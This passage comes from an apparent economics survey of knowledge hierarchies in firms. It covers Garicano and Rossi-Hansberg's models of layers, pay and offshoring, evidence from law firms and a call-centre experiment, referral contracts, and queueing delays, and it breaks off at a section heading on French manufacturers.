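There is another way to get a finite hierarchy. *Coase Meets Bellman* drops the exponential curve and makes learning progressively more expensive within each layer, because adding people to a layer extends its knowledge by less and less. A layer receives a range of problems, learns to solve some of them, and passes on the rest at a surcharge τ, which is proportional to what it costs the layers above to deal with them. In symbols, if layer i learns zᵢ and the next layer up learns zᵢ₊₁, the best arrangement satisfies

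c′(zᵢ) = (1 + τ) · c′(zᵢ₊₁)

as long as the upper layer learns anything, where c′ is the cost of learning one more unit. In other words, learning one more unit costs as much as passing it on. The worker in the exponential model followed the same rule when she compared c with the referrals she would save.

Under this rule, each layer spends less on its last unit of learning than the layer below it. If learning even the first small piece of knowledge has a cost, then at some level it isn't worth starting, and the hierarchy ends there. If the first piece costs almost nothing, the layers continue forever, as in the exponential case. Whether a firm has a natural top therefore depends on the cost of setting up a new layer of expertise, which seems a more plausible consideration than how quickly problems become rarer.

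In this version too, costlier communication means that the lowest layer learns more and the firm has fewer layers. With the cost function that *Coase Meets Bellman* uses for its illustration, raising the surcharge from 10 to 20 percent increases the share of problems that the lowest layer handles from 38 to 60 percent. It also makes each layer 3.0 times as large as the one above, up from 1.8. Costlier communication therefore widens spans here, whereas in the exponential model it narrows them slightly. The results differ because what a layer has to learn sets its size in this version. Both versions predict that cheaper communication reduces worker discretion, so that prediction deserves more confidence than the one about spans.

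### Which problems go to outside consultants

The firm with 1,000 workers had enough work for 0.7 of a third-level solver and 0.06 of a fourth-level one. It couldn't hire a fraction of a person, but it could buy hours from an expert who serves many firms.

Outside help usually costs more per question, because a consultant has to learn how the firm works before she can discuss its problem, and the firm knows less about how good she is. Suppose a consultant costs 50 percent more per question than a fully occupied expert on the staff. Employing an expert is then cheaper only if the firm can keep her busy more than two-thirds of the time. The firm with 1,000 workers should employ its own third-level solver, who would be busy 71 percent of the time, and take fourth-level problems to a consultant. A firm with 500 workers could keep a third-level solver busy only 36 percent of the time, so it should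 take both third-level and fourth-level problems to a consultant.

The problems that leave the firm are always the rarest ones, however difficult or important they are, because fewer questions reach each higher level. A larger firm keeps more of them in-house. For example, a small clinic may have to refer a patient with a rare disease that a hospital can treat itself. In this theory, firms hire consultants because they know more than anyone on the staff, but only because the firm meets such problems too rarely to make it worth teaching an employee to solve them.

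This calculation leaves out bargaining and secrecy, either of which could lead a firm to keep an underused expert on the payroll. A firm may also want an expert available immediately, as a power station does.

The choice resembles one that the economist Ronald Coase described in 1937, when he asked why firms make some things themselves and buy others. He answered that a firm grows until doing one more task inside costs as much as buying it on the market. *Coase Meets Bellman* uses the same equation for a firm that buys a half-finished product from a supplier and for a layer that passes a half-finished range of problems to its superiors. In the mathematics, a layer can therefore be a department or a separate business.

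Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg use that equivalence to model how layers develop over time. Each new layer in the model is a market in which people sell the problems they can't solve to others who can. When a technology is new, people learn only its most common problems. Experts in the rarer ones appear later, one layer after another, and each layer adds less than the one before.

A radically new technology makes existing expertise obsolete, so people have to weigh switching to it against keeping the hierarchy they have built. Cheaper learning always speeds up growth in this model, because it reduces the need for a complex hierarchy and shortens the time it takes to exploit a technology. Cheaper communication always makes people better off, but it can slow growth. If communication is very expensive, hierarchies stay small and people lose little by abandoning them. If it is very cheap, hierarchies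 can exploit any new technology so thoroughly that switching is attractive. At intermediate costs, a hierarchy can be good enough at using the old technology that nobody invests in a new one, and growth may stop.

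## Who becomes a worker, who becomes a solver, and what is each paid?

So far everyone has had the same ability, so pay has differed only to make up for the cost of learning. If some people know much more than others, they are scarce, and firms compete for them. *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2004) works out who would work for whom in such a market, and for how much. *Offshoring in a Knowledge Economy* (Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) has the version that is easiest to calculate. Economists have since used similar two-layer markets to study hidden knowledge and AI, which later sections cover.

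In this version, a person's knowledge z is the share of problems she can solve, between 0 and 1. Someone with more knowledge can solve everything that someone with less can, and more. Nobody can learn anything new. Each person is either a worker, who takes on one job a day, or a solver, who solves problems for a team of workers. A finished job is worth 1, so pay is measured in jobs per day.

### Team size and who works with whom

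A worker with knowledge z refers 1 − z problems a day, and each takes up a share h of a solver's day. A solver with n such workers is fully busy when hn(1 − z) = 1, so her team size is

n(z) = 1/[h(1 − z)]

If answering a question takes half a day, a solver can help two workers who know nothing, or four who can solve half of their problems themselves.

The team finishes every job whose problem the solver can solve, since she knows everything her workers know. Its output is therefore her knowledge times n. More knowledgeable workers raise output only by making a larger team possible, and a larger team is worth most to the solver who can solve the most problems. Competition therefore matches better workers with better solvers. Suppose one solver can solve 80 percent of problems and another can solve them all. If the better solver gets four workers who can solve half of problems, and the other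 gets two who can solve none, the teams finish 4 + 1.6 = 5.6 jobs. If they exchange workers, they finish only 2 + 3.2 = 5.2.

It also produces a single dividing line, z*, with all workers below it and all solvers above it. In *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005) extended the model to several layers and let people choose how much to learn. They proved that people still sort into layers by ability, however ability is distributed.

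### A worked example

Suppose knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and h is 1/2. The first step is to find the dividing line. All the workers with knowledge between 0 and z together need h(z − z²/2) solvers. Because the weakest workers go to the weakest solvers, those solvers are the ones just above z*. The solver of a worker with knowledge z therefore has knowledge

m(z) = z* + h(z − z²/2)

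The best worker, at z*, must be matched with the best solver, at 1. Setting m(z*) = 1 with h = 1/2 gives z*² − 6z* + 4 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is z* = 3 − √5, or about 0.764. About 76 percent of people are therefore workers, and teams range from two to about 8.5 workers per solver.

The next step is pay. Suppose a worker learns enough to ask 0.01 fewer questions a day. Her team finishes no more jobs per worker, because her solver already knew those answers. The firm saves 0.01 × h of the solver's day, and competition raises the worker's wage by what that time is worth. If w is the worker's wage and R is her solver's pay, then

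w′(z) = h · R

where w′(z) is the rise in the wage for each extra unit of knowledge. The solver keeps what the team produces after wages, so R = n(m − w). Substituting this and solving gives

w(z) = z* − a(1 − z) + ¼z²

where a is the rate at which wages start to rise at the bottom. The value of a comes from the person exactly at the dividing line, who must earn the same in either job or she would switch. As a solver, she has two workers who know nothing and earns 2(z* − w(0)), which equals 2a. As a worker, she earns 0.764 − 0.236a + 0.146. The two are equal when a is about 0.407.

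| Worker's knowledge | Worker's pay | Workers in the team | Solver's knowledge | Solver's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 2.7 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 4 | 0.95 | 1.31 |
| 0.76 | 0.81 | 8.5 | 1 | 1.58 |

Someone who can't solve any problems still earns 0.36, because she provides the working time that solvers need. People finish an average of 0.69 jobs each, compared with 0.50 if everyone worked alone. Everyone gains, but the person at the dividing line between workers and solvers gains least, earning 0.81 instead of 0.76.

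Pay is convex in knowledge, meaning that each further bit of knowledge raises it by more than the last. The rate of increase changes most sharply at the line between workers and solvers. An extra 0.01 of knowledge lets the top solver complete 0.01 more of the jobs of each of her 8.5 workers, which adds 0.085 to her pay. The same gain by the best worker saves that worker's solver 0.005 of a day, which is worth 0.008. The solver's extra knowledge is worth about ten times as much because she uses it on the whole team's problems. Among workers, pay also rises faster towards the top, because better workers save the time of better-paid solvers.

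Workers could also sell their unsolved problems to solvers, as in the growth model of the previous section, and Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg show that this would not change anyone's pay. In the example, a problem that someone who knows nothing couldn't solve would sell for 0.36, while one that the best worker couldn't solve would sell for only 0.21, because it is more likely to be hard. These prices assume that buyers know how good the seller is, and the next section covers the case where they don't.

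The limit of two layers affects the example, though. The top solver could answer two questions a day that weaker solvers had failed on, and so rescue two jobs. That is more than the 1.58 she earns, so a third layer could be profitable. In their 2004 article, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg calculate that two layers are enough in this case only if answering a question takes at least three-quarters of a day. When it takes longer than that, some people in the middle prefer to work alone.

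### Cheaper communication and cheaper learning

The table shows what happens if a question takes a quarter of a day instead of half, still with two layers.

| | h = 1/2 | h = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are workers | 76% | 88% |
| Largest team | 8.5 | 32 |
| Pay of the least knowledgeable worker | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Pay at the dividing line | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Pay of the top solver | 1.58 | 1.82 |
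| Jobs finished per head | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The pay gap between the best-paid and worst-paid workers narrows from 0.46 to 0.30. A worker's knowledge is valuable because it saves a solver's time, and each question now takes less of that time. The gap among solvers widens from 0.76 to 0.88 because the best solvers can help many more people.

The change lowers some people's pay. Someone who can solve 87.7 percent of problems earned 1.07 as a solver before the change. Afterwards she is at the dividing line between workers and solvers and earns 0.94, because firms need fewer solvers and prefer better ones. In their survey, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call a related effect "the shadow of superstars". The best workers used to be the only ones who worked with the top experts. When communication becomes easier, those experts can hire many people who know little, so the best workers lose much of their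 advantage.

The effect on the gap between solvers and workers is less clear. In the example, the average solver earns 0.56 more than the average worker before the change and 0.49 more after it. The 2004 article also includes a case in which rarer problems are harder and h falls from 0.8 to 0.2. In that case, the ratio of the highest pay to the lowest falls from 3.1 to 1.2 among workers and rises from 1.25 to 5.0 among solvers, but it barely changes for the population as a whole.

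The results are stronger when people can learn. In the 2005 model, abler people learn to solve each unit of problems at a lower cost. A slightly abler person saves a little on every unit she learns, so pay rises with ability at a rate equal to the amount that people at that ability level choose to learn. Anything that leads a group to learn more therefore increases inequality within the group.

When communication gets easier, workers learn less and their pay becomes more equal, while solvers learn more and their pay becomes less equal. When learning gets easier, pay becomes less equal in both groups. The numerical examples in the 2005 paper show the size of these changes, measured by the standard deviation of pay. Workers here include the self-employed, and a higher t means that learning is harder.

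| Case | Among workers | Among solvers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive learning (t = 1.9), h = 0.8 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.057 |
| Cheaper learning (t = 1.1), h = 0.8 | 0.119 | 0.132 | 0.206 |
| Cheaper learning and communication (t = 1.1), h = 0.7 | 0.091 | 0.243 | 0.300 |

In the first case, workers learn nothing and all earn the same. In the last case, the economy adds a third layer, and the most able person's span rises from about 6 to 110. She earns far more than the solvers below her, though she doesn't know much more. The wider pay gap between solvers and workers therefore comes from extra learning and extra layers, which the simple example excludes.

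### Does this match the history of US wages?

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg compared these predictions with US wages since the 1970s. In the 1980s and early 1990s, wage inequality rose generally, while studies of firms found fewer layers, wider spans and more worker autonomy. Easier learning should cause all of these changes, and computers were making information much easier to process and look up. From the late 1990s, the gap between high and middle earners kept growing, but the gap between middle and low earners stopped growing or shrank. That fits a period when communication was getting easier as email and mobile phones spread. There were no systematic studies of how firms reorganised in those later years, so Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg could offer only a prediction.

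They did find that average firm size and wage inequality moved in opposite directions between 1976 and 2000, with a correlation of −0.95. This is weaker support than it looks, because two series that each drift for decades can easily be highly correlated. The correlation between year-to-year changes in firm size and wage inequality is only −0.48. Neither figure shows that technology caused either change.

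The date given for the big fall in communication costs also varies. The 2005 paper puts it in the late 1990s. The later survey has it starting in the late 1980s, which fits the survey's wage data better, because the gap between middle and low earners begins to shrink in 1986. Many labour economists explain the same pattern by saying that computers replaced routine tasks, which people in the middle of the pay scale tended to do. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg regard that account as compatible with theirs. If so, we can't choose between them from wages alone. A better test, covered in a later section, is whether firms changed as the theory predicts.

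### When teams can cross borders

Antràs and colleagues used the two-layer market to study what happens when solvers in a rich country, the North, can help workers in a poor one, the South. In their model, the two countries have equal populations. Knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the North, and from 0 to some lower maximum in the South. When the border opens, people can work with anyone in either country, and a question takes as long across the border as within a country.

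Suppose the most knowledgeable southerner can solve 40 percent of problems, and h is 1/2. Before the border opens, the North is the economy in the worked example. Afterwards, the worldwide dividing line between workers and solvers is 0.43, so every southerner is a worker with a northern solver. Northerners between 0.43 and 0.76, who used to be workers, become solvers.

| Person | Pay before | Pay after |
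|---|---|---|
| Southerner who knows nothing | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Most knowledgeable southerner (0.4) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Northerner who knows nothing | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Northerner with the same knowledge (0.4) | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Northerner with knowledge 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Most knowledgeable northerner (1) | 1.58 | 1.89 |

World output rises by 14 percent, and average income rises in both countries, but northerners who can solve fewer than about half of their problems earn less. The South's top solvers also earn less, because they now compete with better solvers from the North.

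Antràs and colleagues prove that inequality always rises among southern workers, because all of them get better solvers, which makes their knowledge worth more. Among northern workers, the least knowledgeable lose the help of good solvers, while the most knowledgeable gain because they need less time from top solvers, who are now in greater demand. Inequality among northern workers rises if communication takes little time and southerners know relatively little, and it falls if communication takes a lot of time and the countries are similar. Antràs and colleagues suggest that this could explain why other economists found that offshoring raised US wage inequality in the 1980s but not in the 1970s.

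The model also implies that the North will appear to run a large trade deficit if trade statistics miss the problem-solving services it exports. The South makes more of the goods and pays for those services in goods.

The example probably overstates the South's gain from opening the border because it understates what southerners could have earned beforehand. The model doesn't let people work alone, but about a third of southerners in the example would have earned more alone than they did in teams before the border opened. The model also allows only two layers, which leaves no place for local managers between northern solvers and southern workers. *Organizing Offshoring* (Antràs, Rossi-Hansberg and Garicano, 2008) adds them, which makes a country's supply of management skills part of its appeal to foreign firms.

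### How much does hierarchy add in law firms?

Law firms are a good place to measure the value of a hierarchy because their work is largely problem-solving and their ranks are similar everywhere. Partners are the solvers and associates are the workers. In *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard (2016) used confidential 1992 Census of Services data on 9,283 US law offices, including revenue, numbers of partners and associates, and associates' pay. They estimated that hierarchy raises lawyers' output by at least 30 percent.

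Nobody observes what a partner with associates would produce without them, so Garicano and Hubbard assumed that the revenue of a partner with n associates equals the value of the partner's skill times (n + 1)^θ. If θ were 1, the partner's skill would apply to all of each associate's time. A lower value means the team loses time to coordination.

They estimated θ from hiring decisions. A partner should hire associates until one more adds only enough revenue to cover their cost. Under this formula, an extra associate adds θ times the average revenue per lawyer, so θ is the cost of an extra associate divided by that average. The cost averaged at least $139,000 a year, including support staff, overheads and the higher pay needed to attract better associates. Their estimate of θ for general practice was 0.71, which means a first associate adds about 64 percent of a person's time. Estimates ranged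 from about 0.50 for lawyers who represent plaintiffs in negligence cases to 0.87 for corporate lawyers.

Knowing θ, Garicano and Hubbard could estimate from each office's revenue what its partners would have brought in working alone. For comparison, they assumed that partners and associates each took a representative share of the office's cases and never helped each other. They valued an associate's solo work at her actual pay, which is generous, since she presumably took the job because it paid better than working alone. Revenue per lawyer would then have been at most $175,000, against the actual $227,000. The median gain from working together was 26 percent, and a tenth of lawyers worked in offices that gained 58 percent or more.

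The words "at least" are there mainly because of a known bias. Some offices can attract associates cheaply and so hire more of them, which makes better associates look less expensive than they are and makes the estimate of θ too low. Even if the extra pay for better associates were ten times the estimate, the gain would be 40 percent instead of 30, so the bias probably isn't large.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation keeps every client at the same office. If partners couldn't delegate, clients would take simple cases to less skilled lawyers and hard ones to better lawyers, which would recover some of the loss. The 30 percent therefore measures what dividing the work adds for a given set of clients, and the economy would lose less than that if hierarchies disappeared. The data also don't record referrals. Associates may be useful partly because they do long, tedious work that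 partners could do but would rather not.

The evidence on matching is mixed. The theory implies that offices with more associates per partner need better associates and should pay them more. In offices that mainly serve businesses and don't litigate, average associate pay was at least $7,750 higher for each additional associate per partner. Garicano and Hubbard found no such relationship in litigation offices or in those that mainly serve individuals.

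Hierarchy also made lawyers' earnings less equal. Lawyers at the 95th percentile earned 4.8 times the median, compared with an estimated 3.7 times without hierarchies. Nearly all the difference came from the top of the business and litigation offices. *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2007), an earlier version of the study, called the effects on output and earnings "substantial but not dramatic", because legal problems are varied and clients need tailored answers. A partner has to spend time on each problem, which limits how many associates she can help.

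Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs*, applied the same method to four censuses from 1977 to 1992. Coordination became easier over the period. A first associate extended a partner's skill by about 30 percent more in 1992 than in 1977, and the lawyers with the most associates had almost 50 percent more of them. These changes account for about two-thirds of the growth in inequality among top lawyers, but for little of the growing gap between top lawyers and the rest. Lexis, a computer service for legal research that spread during the period, may have made coordination easier, but the data can't show how.

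## What happens when workers refer too many problems, or too few?

The models described so far rule out bad referrals by assuming that the firm sees every problem, workers refer exactly the ones they can't solve, and solvers never keep anyone waiting. Garicano ended his 2000 article by naming two difficulties he had left unsolved. Workers may refer too many problems (over-referral) or too few (under-referral).

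### Questions that workers could have answered

Suppose each worker does one job a day and refers 20 percent of jobs to a solver, who spends a quarter of her day on each referral. She can answer four questions a day, enough for a team of 20. If the workers start referring another 10 percent of their jobs, which they could have finished themselves with some effort, she has time for a team of only about 13.

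If the team stays at 20, she gets six questions a day and can answer four. She can't tell which ones need her help until she has discussed them, so she answers them in the order they arrive. On average, 1.3 of her four answers go to people who didn't need help, and 1.3 jobs that did need her help go unfinished. The team finishes at most 18.7 jobs a day instead of 20.

Workers ask too often because a question saves them effort but takes time from the solver and from colleagues who need her. A foreman can see that a machinist has brought him a loose clamp, but not how hard she looked for it. The firm could charge workers for each question, but it would have to set the price carefully. Suppose a question takes a quarter of the solver's day, which is worth 0.4 of a finished job, and the worker gets a bonus worth 0.2 of a job for each one she finishes. If she has to pay the full 0.4, she will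 never ask, even when the solver would certainly rescue the job. If she pays a fifth of that, to match her fifth of the benefit, she will ask about a problem she can't solve whenever the chance of an answer is above 40 percent, which is what the firm wants. She will still ask about some problems she could have solved alone, because she bears all the effort of solving them herself.

Better-trained workers also ask less, as an experiment in a later section shows, while AI systems that make mistakes can add to the referrals.

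### Why people don't ask

Firms have more trouble noticing under-referral than over-referral, because managers don't hear the questions that workers keep to themselves. A worker may avoid asking for help out of pride or fear of looking incompetent. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, found signs of this reluctance in a call centre that sold television, phone and internet packages.

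The firm assigned calls at random, so salespeople in the same division got the same mix of customers. Even so, a salesperson at the 75th percentile brought in about 48 percent more revenue per call than one at the 25th. Managers and staff attributed the gap partly to know-how, such as which products to bundle or what to offer a customer who doesn't qualify for a promotion.

For four weeks in the summer of 2017, the researchers gave each of 653 salespeople a randomly chosen partner. They also divided the salespeople into four groups, according to who their manager was:

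- A control group only had each pair's joint results put on display.
- A second group had structured meetings, in which partners used worksheets to discuss their difficulties and write down each other's advice.
- A third group could earn rewards for raising the pair's joint revenue.
- A fourth group had both the meetings and the rewards.

Another 83 salespeople, in an office 600 miles away, knew nothing about the experiment and provided a second comparison.

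During the four weeks, meetings raised revenue per call by 24 percent, and rewards alone by 13 percent. Adding rewards to the meetings made little difference. Twenty weeks later, both groups that had held meetings were still selling 18 to 21 percent more than the control groups, while the group with only rewards had lost its gain. In the journal version, the researchers gave a more cautious figure of more than 15 percent for the meetings.

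The results suggest that strong salespeople could have given a lot of useful help with very little sacrifice, but people hadn't asked for it. Weak salespeople gained most from strong partners, whose own sales held steady. If the best salespeople had been unwilling to help, rewarding them should have worked better. In surveys, people could identify the high performers and expected help from them to raise their own pay. But one salesperson told the researchers that an "intimidation factor" had stopped her from asking, and that the meetings gave her an excuse to talk to one of the company's best sellers.

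However, the partners were colleagues of equal rank, and they mostly discussed how to sell rather than a problem with a customer waiting on the line, so the experiment doesn't measure how often workers fail to refer problems to a solver. It does raise a difficulty for the basic model, in which an answer solves one problem and the worker learns nothing from it. The salespeople kept most of their gains after the meetings stopped, although managers thought some of them also kept asking each other for advice. If people learn from answers, a firm should want new workers to ask more often than the model implies.

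### When a good problem is worth keeping

Some workers have a financial reason not to refer. Unlike the machinist with a job she can't finish, a lawyer can usually earn something from a case that a better lawyer should have. *Referrals* (Garicano and Santos, 2004) studies cases of this kind, where one person ends up handling the whole problem and only the person who diagnosed it knows what it is worth.

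Suppose three-quarters of the injury claims that reach a general lawyer are ordinary and the rest are serious. He can make $4,000 from an ordinary claim and $20,000 from a serious one. A trial specialist could make $5,000 and $60,000 from the same claims, but the time each takes her is worth $6,000 elsewhere, so she should take only the serious ones. He won't sell her a serious claim for less than $20,000, and at that price he would sell her the ordinary ones too. If she can't tell them apart before buying, a claim is worth $18,750 to her on average, or $12,750 after allowing for her time, so she won't pay $20,000. The general lawyer therefore keeps the serious claims, and each yields $34,000 less than it would have with the specialist, even after allowing for her time.

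She can't easily protect herself by meeting the client first, because she might then sign the client up and leave the general lawyer with nothing.

A fixed price works well when problems move down. If clients came to the specialist first, she would keep the serious claims and gladly pass on the ordinary ones, which is efficient. A fixed price also works between people with unrelated skills. A divorce lawyer will refer a patent case for nothing, because she can't make money from it. The difficulty arises only when problems have to move up, as they do in a knowledge hierarchy.

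Lawyers often deal with this problem by sharing the fee. If the general lawyer gets 40 percent of the specialist's fee, he receives $24,000 for a serious claim and $2,000 for an ordinary one, so he refers the serious claims and keeps the rest. But the specialist does all the work on those claims for 60 percent of the money. An extra week of work that costs her $5,000 and adds $7,000 to the fee would be worthwhile overall, but she doesn't do it because her share of the increase is only $4,200.

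Garicano and Santos allow for more sophisticated contracts than a flat percentage, but these create a similar conflict. To stop the general lawyer from passing off an ordinary claim as a serious one, a contract has to pay him little if the result is poor. The specialist then keeps most of the money from a poor result, so she may be tempted to do little work and blame the claim.

In their model, a case yields skill × effort × value, and effort e costs the person handling it e²/2. The table uses values from one of their examples, in which an ordinary case has value 1.4 and the specialist's time is worth 1.15 elsewhere. It assumes that the general lawyer is half as skilled as the specialist. The specialist's efficient effort then equals the value of the case.

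| Value of a serious case | Specialist's effort under the best sharing contract | Net gain if referred under that contract | Net gain if the general lawyer keeps it | Net gain if referred with efficient effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.78 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 2.48 | 2.00 | 6.85 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 3.45 | 3.13 | 11.35 |
| 6 | 1.02 | 4.43 | 4.50 | 16.85 |

As serious cases become more valuable, the contract must keep the specialist's effort further below the efficient level. At a value of 6, the general lawyer does better by keeping the case. A market for referrals therefore fails for the cases that most need an expert.

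### What partnerships add

Partners agree in advance who will handle which cases and how they will divide the income, including income from cases that nobody refers. They bill clients jointly, so each can see what the others bring in. A partner gains less by keeping a case he should refer, because he has to share the proceeds. The specialist also has more to lose by slacking, because a partnership can promise her more for a good result than she would earn in a market. There, competition for good cases pushes her earnings on them down to what she could make elsewhere.

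The outcome is nearly the reverse of the market's. If serious cases are valuable enough, a partnership can always get the right cases to the right people, with efficient effort. By the same formulas, it would do this for every row in the table. When serious and ordinary cases are closer in value, it may have to weaken partners' incentives to work on the ordinary ones. But these results depend on elaborate contracts. If partners can only use fixed percentages, some effort is always lost.

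Sometimes it is best to accept over-referral. A general lawyer could pay a specialist a retainer that entitles him to hand over any case for a fixed fee, and he would then hand over all of them. In another of Garicano and Santos's examples, the retainer is the best arrangement if fewer than 48 percent of cases are ordinary, and a partnership is best between 48 and 93 percent. Above 93 percent, serious cases are so rare that the general lawyer should keep everything.

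The accounting firm Andersen shows how hard it can be to set the shares. Its auditors came across consulting work while auditing clients. At first, auditors and consultants split all their income equally, so the auditors had no reason to keep the work, but the consultants had little reason to work hard and could have earned more elsewhere. In 1988 they separated the two incomes, and consulting, the more profitable side, gave auditing 15 percent of its income. An auditor who found a consulting job could now refer it and receive 15 percent of the income, or keep it and receive all of the income. Auditors began to keep the work, and in 1998 the consultants asked for arbitration to split the firm.

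Many law firms use a formula between these extremes. A common formula, named after the Boston firm Hale & Dorr, gives 60 percent of income to the partners who did the work and 30 percent to those who brought in the client, and treats the other 10 percent as profit credit.

The choice of specialties within a firm also fits the theory. Wall Street firms combine securities, merger and banking law, where a partner could plausibly keep a case that should go to a colleague. They send maritime cases to other firms, and law firms in referral networks don't normally charge each other for such referrals. If lawyers formed partnerships mainly to share risk, we would expect them to choose unrelated specialties. But Garicano and Santos had no data on the cases that lawyers kept, so they couldn't test whether under-referral is worst for the most valuable ones.

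### When nobody can tell who knows what

The general lawyer at least knew the specialist was better. Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Optimal Contracting and the Organization of Knowledge*, considered a market in which people cannot judge how hard a question is or how much the person offering to answer it knows.

Their model is like the two-layer market of the previous section. If knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a question takes 0.8 of a solver's day, the best arrangement has three groups. People who can solve less than 58 percent of problems should be workers with a solver to ask. Those who can solve more than 67 percent should be solvers. The people in between should work alone, because the problems they can't solve are too hard to be worth a solver's time and they don't know enough to be solvers.

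In a spot market, a worker looks for a solver only after she has failed to solve a problem herself. Solvers have to buy the problem outright, so that they make money only if they solve it, which keeps people with middling knowledge from posing as solvers. The weakest solver would pay 0.134 of the value of a finished job for a problem from someone who knows nothing, because the solver has a 67 percent chance of solving it. But a person who can solve 62 percent of problems could sell her failures for the same price by claiming to know nothing. The solver would have only a 13 percent chance of solving one of these failures, because the seller can already solve nearly everything the solver can.

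Economists call goods whose faults the buyer can't see "lemons", after George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars. Lemons are usually the worst goods on offer, but here they are people of middling knowledge. Fuchs and colleagues prove that whenever some people ought to work alone, no spot contract can keep these lemons out of the market.

A contract that people sign before they start work can do so. The solver pays each worker a fixed wage, plus a bonus for every problem the worker solves alone, and keeps everything else the team earns. Workers choose from a menu, which in the example looks like this, measured in finished jobs:

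| Worker's knowledge | Fixed wage | Bonus for solving a problem alone | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.58 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |

A more knowledgeable worker earns the bonus more often, so she accepts a lower wage in exchange for a higher bonus. The person who can solve 62 percent of problems would now average only 0.47 if she claimed to know nothing, because she would have to give up nearly half the value of each job she finished herself. She would make 0.61 by posing as the weakest solver and 0.62 by working alone, so she stays out of the market.

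The solver in this arrangement is much like an employer who pays wages and bonuses, takes the profit, and knows more than anyone who works for her. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that this is why the most expert people tend to own law and consulting firms, while the suppliers of capital tend to own factories. When some people should work alone, this is the only contract of its kind that puts everyone in the right job.

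Spot markets can sometimes work too when questions take so little time that nobody should work alone. This may explain the growth of online exchanges such as InnoCentive, where companies post problems for strangers to solve. InnoCentive had more than 300,000 registered solvers by August 2013. But solvers' pay has to depend on success. If they earn the same fee whether or not they solve the problem, the people who know least gain the most by becoming solvers, and the market collapses. Licensing, as with surgeons, is one way to prevent this.

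The contract pays a worker nothing when the solver handles her problem. In the model she asks for help anyway, because she loses nothing by asking, and nobody chooses how hard to try. In the call centre, where workers seem to have felt they had something to lose by asking, a worker on this contract might well keep quiet. The solution also ignores the problems that arise when a solver gets a random number of questions, which Fuchs and colleagues mention as a drawback of forming teams in advance.

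### Waiting for a busy solver

In the formulas for team size, every solver is busy all day and nobody waits for her. Both can be true only if questions arrive at perfectly regular intervals. When they arrive at random, the solver sometimes has nothing to do for an hour, and she can't use that hour later, when five people turn up at once. She catches up after each busy spell if she has some spare time, but if she has only just enough time for the average number of questions, the queue tends to grow without limit.

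In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before the solver starts on a question is

ρ/(1 − ρ)

times as long as it takes to answer one, where ρ is the share of her time that questions take up. The wait is four times as long as an answer if she is busy 80 percent of the time, and nine times as long at 90 percent. The table applies this to the team from the start of this section. Each answer takes two hours of an eight-hour day, and workers refer a fifth of their jobs.

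| Workers per solver | Share of the solver's time in use | Average wait, in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 |
| 16 | 80% | 8 |
| 18 | 90% | 18 |
| 19 | 95% | 38 |
| 20 | 100% | no limit |

The team of 20 that the basic model recommends would therefore not work. A firm that wants answers within a day can have only about 16 workers on the team. Referring too many problems also does much more damage when there is a queue. If 16 workers refer 24 percent of their jobs instead of 20 percent, the average wait rises from one working day to six.

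The simplest model assumes that some questions take much longer than others. If every answer took exactly two hours, waits would be half as long, but they would still grow without limit as solvers approached 100 percent of their capacity. In a real firm, workers might stop producing while they wait, which keeps the queue from growing longer than the team, but the firm then loses their output. Sharing solvers shortens the waits. If two solvers serve 32 workers together, instead of 16 each, the average wait falls from eight hours to about three and a half, because one can take a question while the other is busy. This gives large firms an advantage that the basic model omits.

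Beggs (2001), in *Queues and Hierarchies*, included delay in a model of how firms choose a hierarchy. Workers in the model differ in the range of tasks they can perform, and the best structure balances the saving from using less skilled people against the delay to tasks that pass through several layers. Extra layers are therefore less attractive than in the basic model, especially for a firm whose customers won't wait. The rarest problems wait longest, since they can join a new queue at each level. If the foreman and the engineer are each busy 80 percent of the time and take two hours over each question, the machinist with the bent shafts waits an average of two working days before anyone tells her to heat-treat the bars.

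Waiting also affects what workers choose to refer. A machinist who expects to lose a day will probably check the clamps again before she asks, so a queue discourages unnecessary questions much as a fee would. Unlike a fee, the wait provides no income to anyone, and it may also lead her to guess at a problem she should have taken to the engineer.

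## Do real firms have the layers the theory predicts?

Official statistics record people's occupations, hours and pay, but not who asks whom for help at work, so economists can't count referrals across thousands of firms. Caliendo and Rossi-Hansberg's 2012 model, in which every firm has one person at the top, makes predictions about occupations, hours and pay. Economists have tested these predictions in France and Portugal.

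### What should happen to pay when a firm grows

In this model, knowledge and pay rise in every layer when a firm grows without adding a layer, and fall in the existing layers when it adds one. In the example from an earlier section, a firm with one boss grew from 12 workers to 23 before it was worth appointing foremen. If someone who has learned nothing earns the value of three-quarters of a finished job a day, roughly what the firm nets per head, that growth raises the workers' pay by about 7 percent.

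When the firm appoints three foremen at 24 workers, the workers' pay falls by about 11 percent. Average pay in the second layer falls by about 22 percent, because the boss used to occupy that layer alone and had learned 3.5 units of problems, whereas each foreman learns only 1.1 units and passes the rest up.

Many theories imply that a growing firm pays its staff more, but few imply that adding a layer lowers average pay in all the other layers, so the second prediction is a better test.

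### French manufacturers

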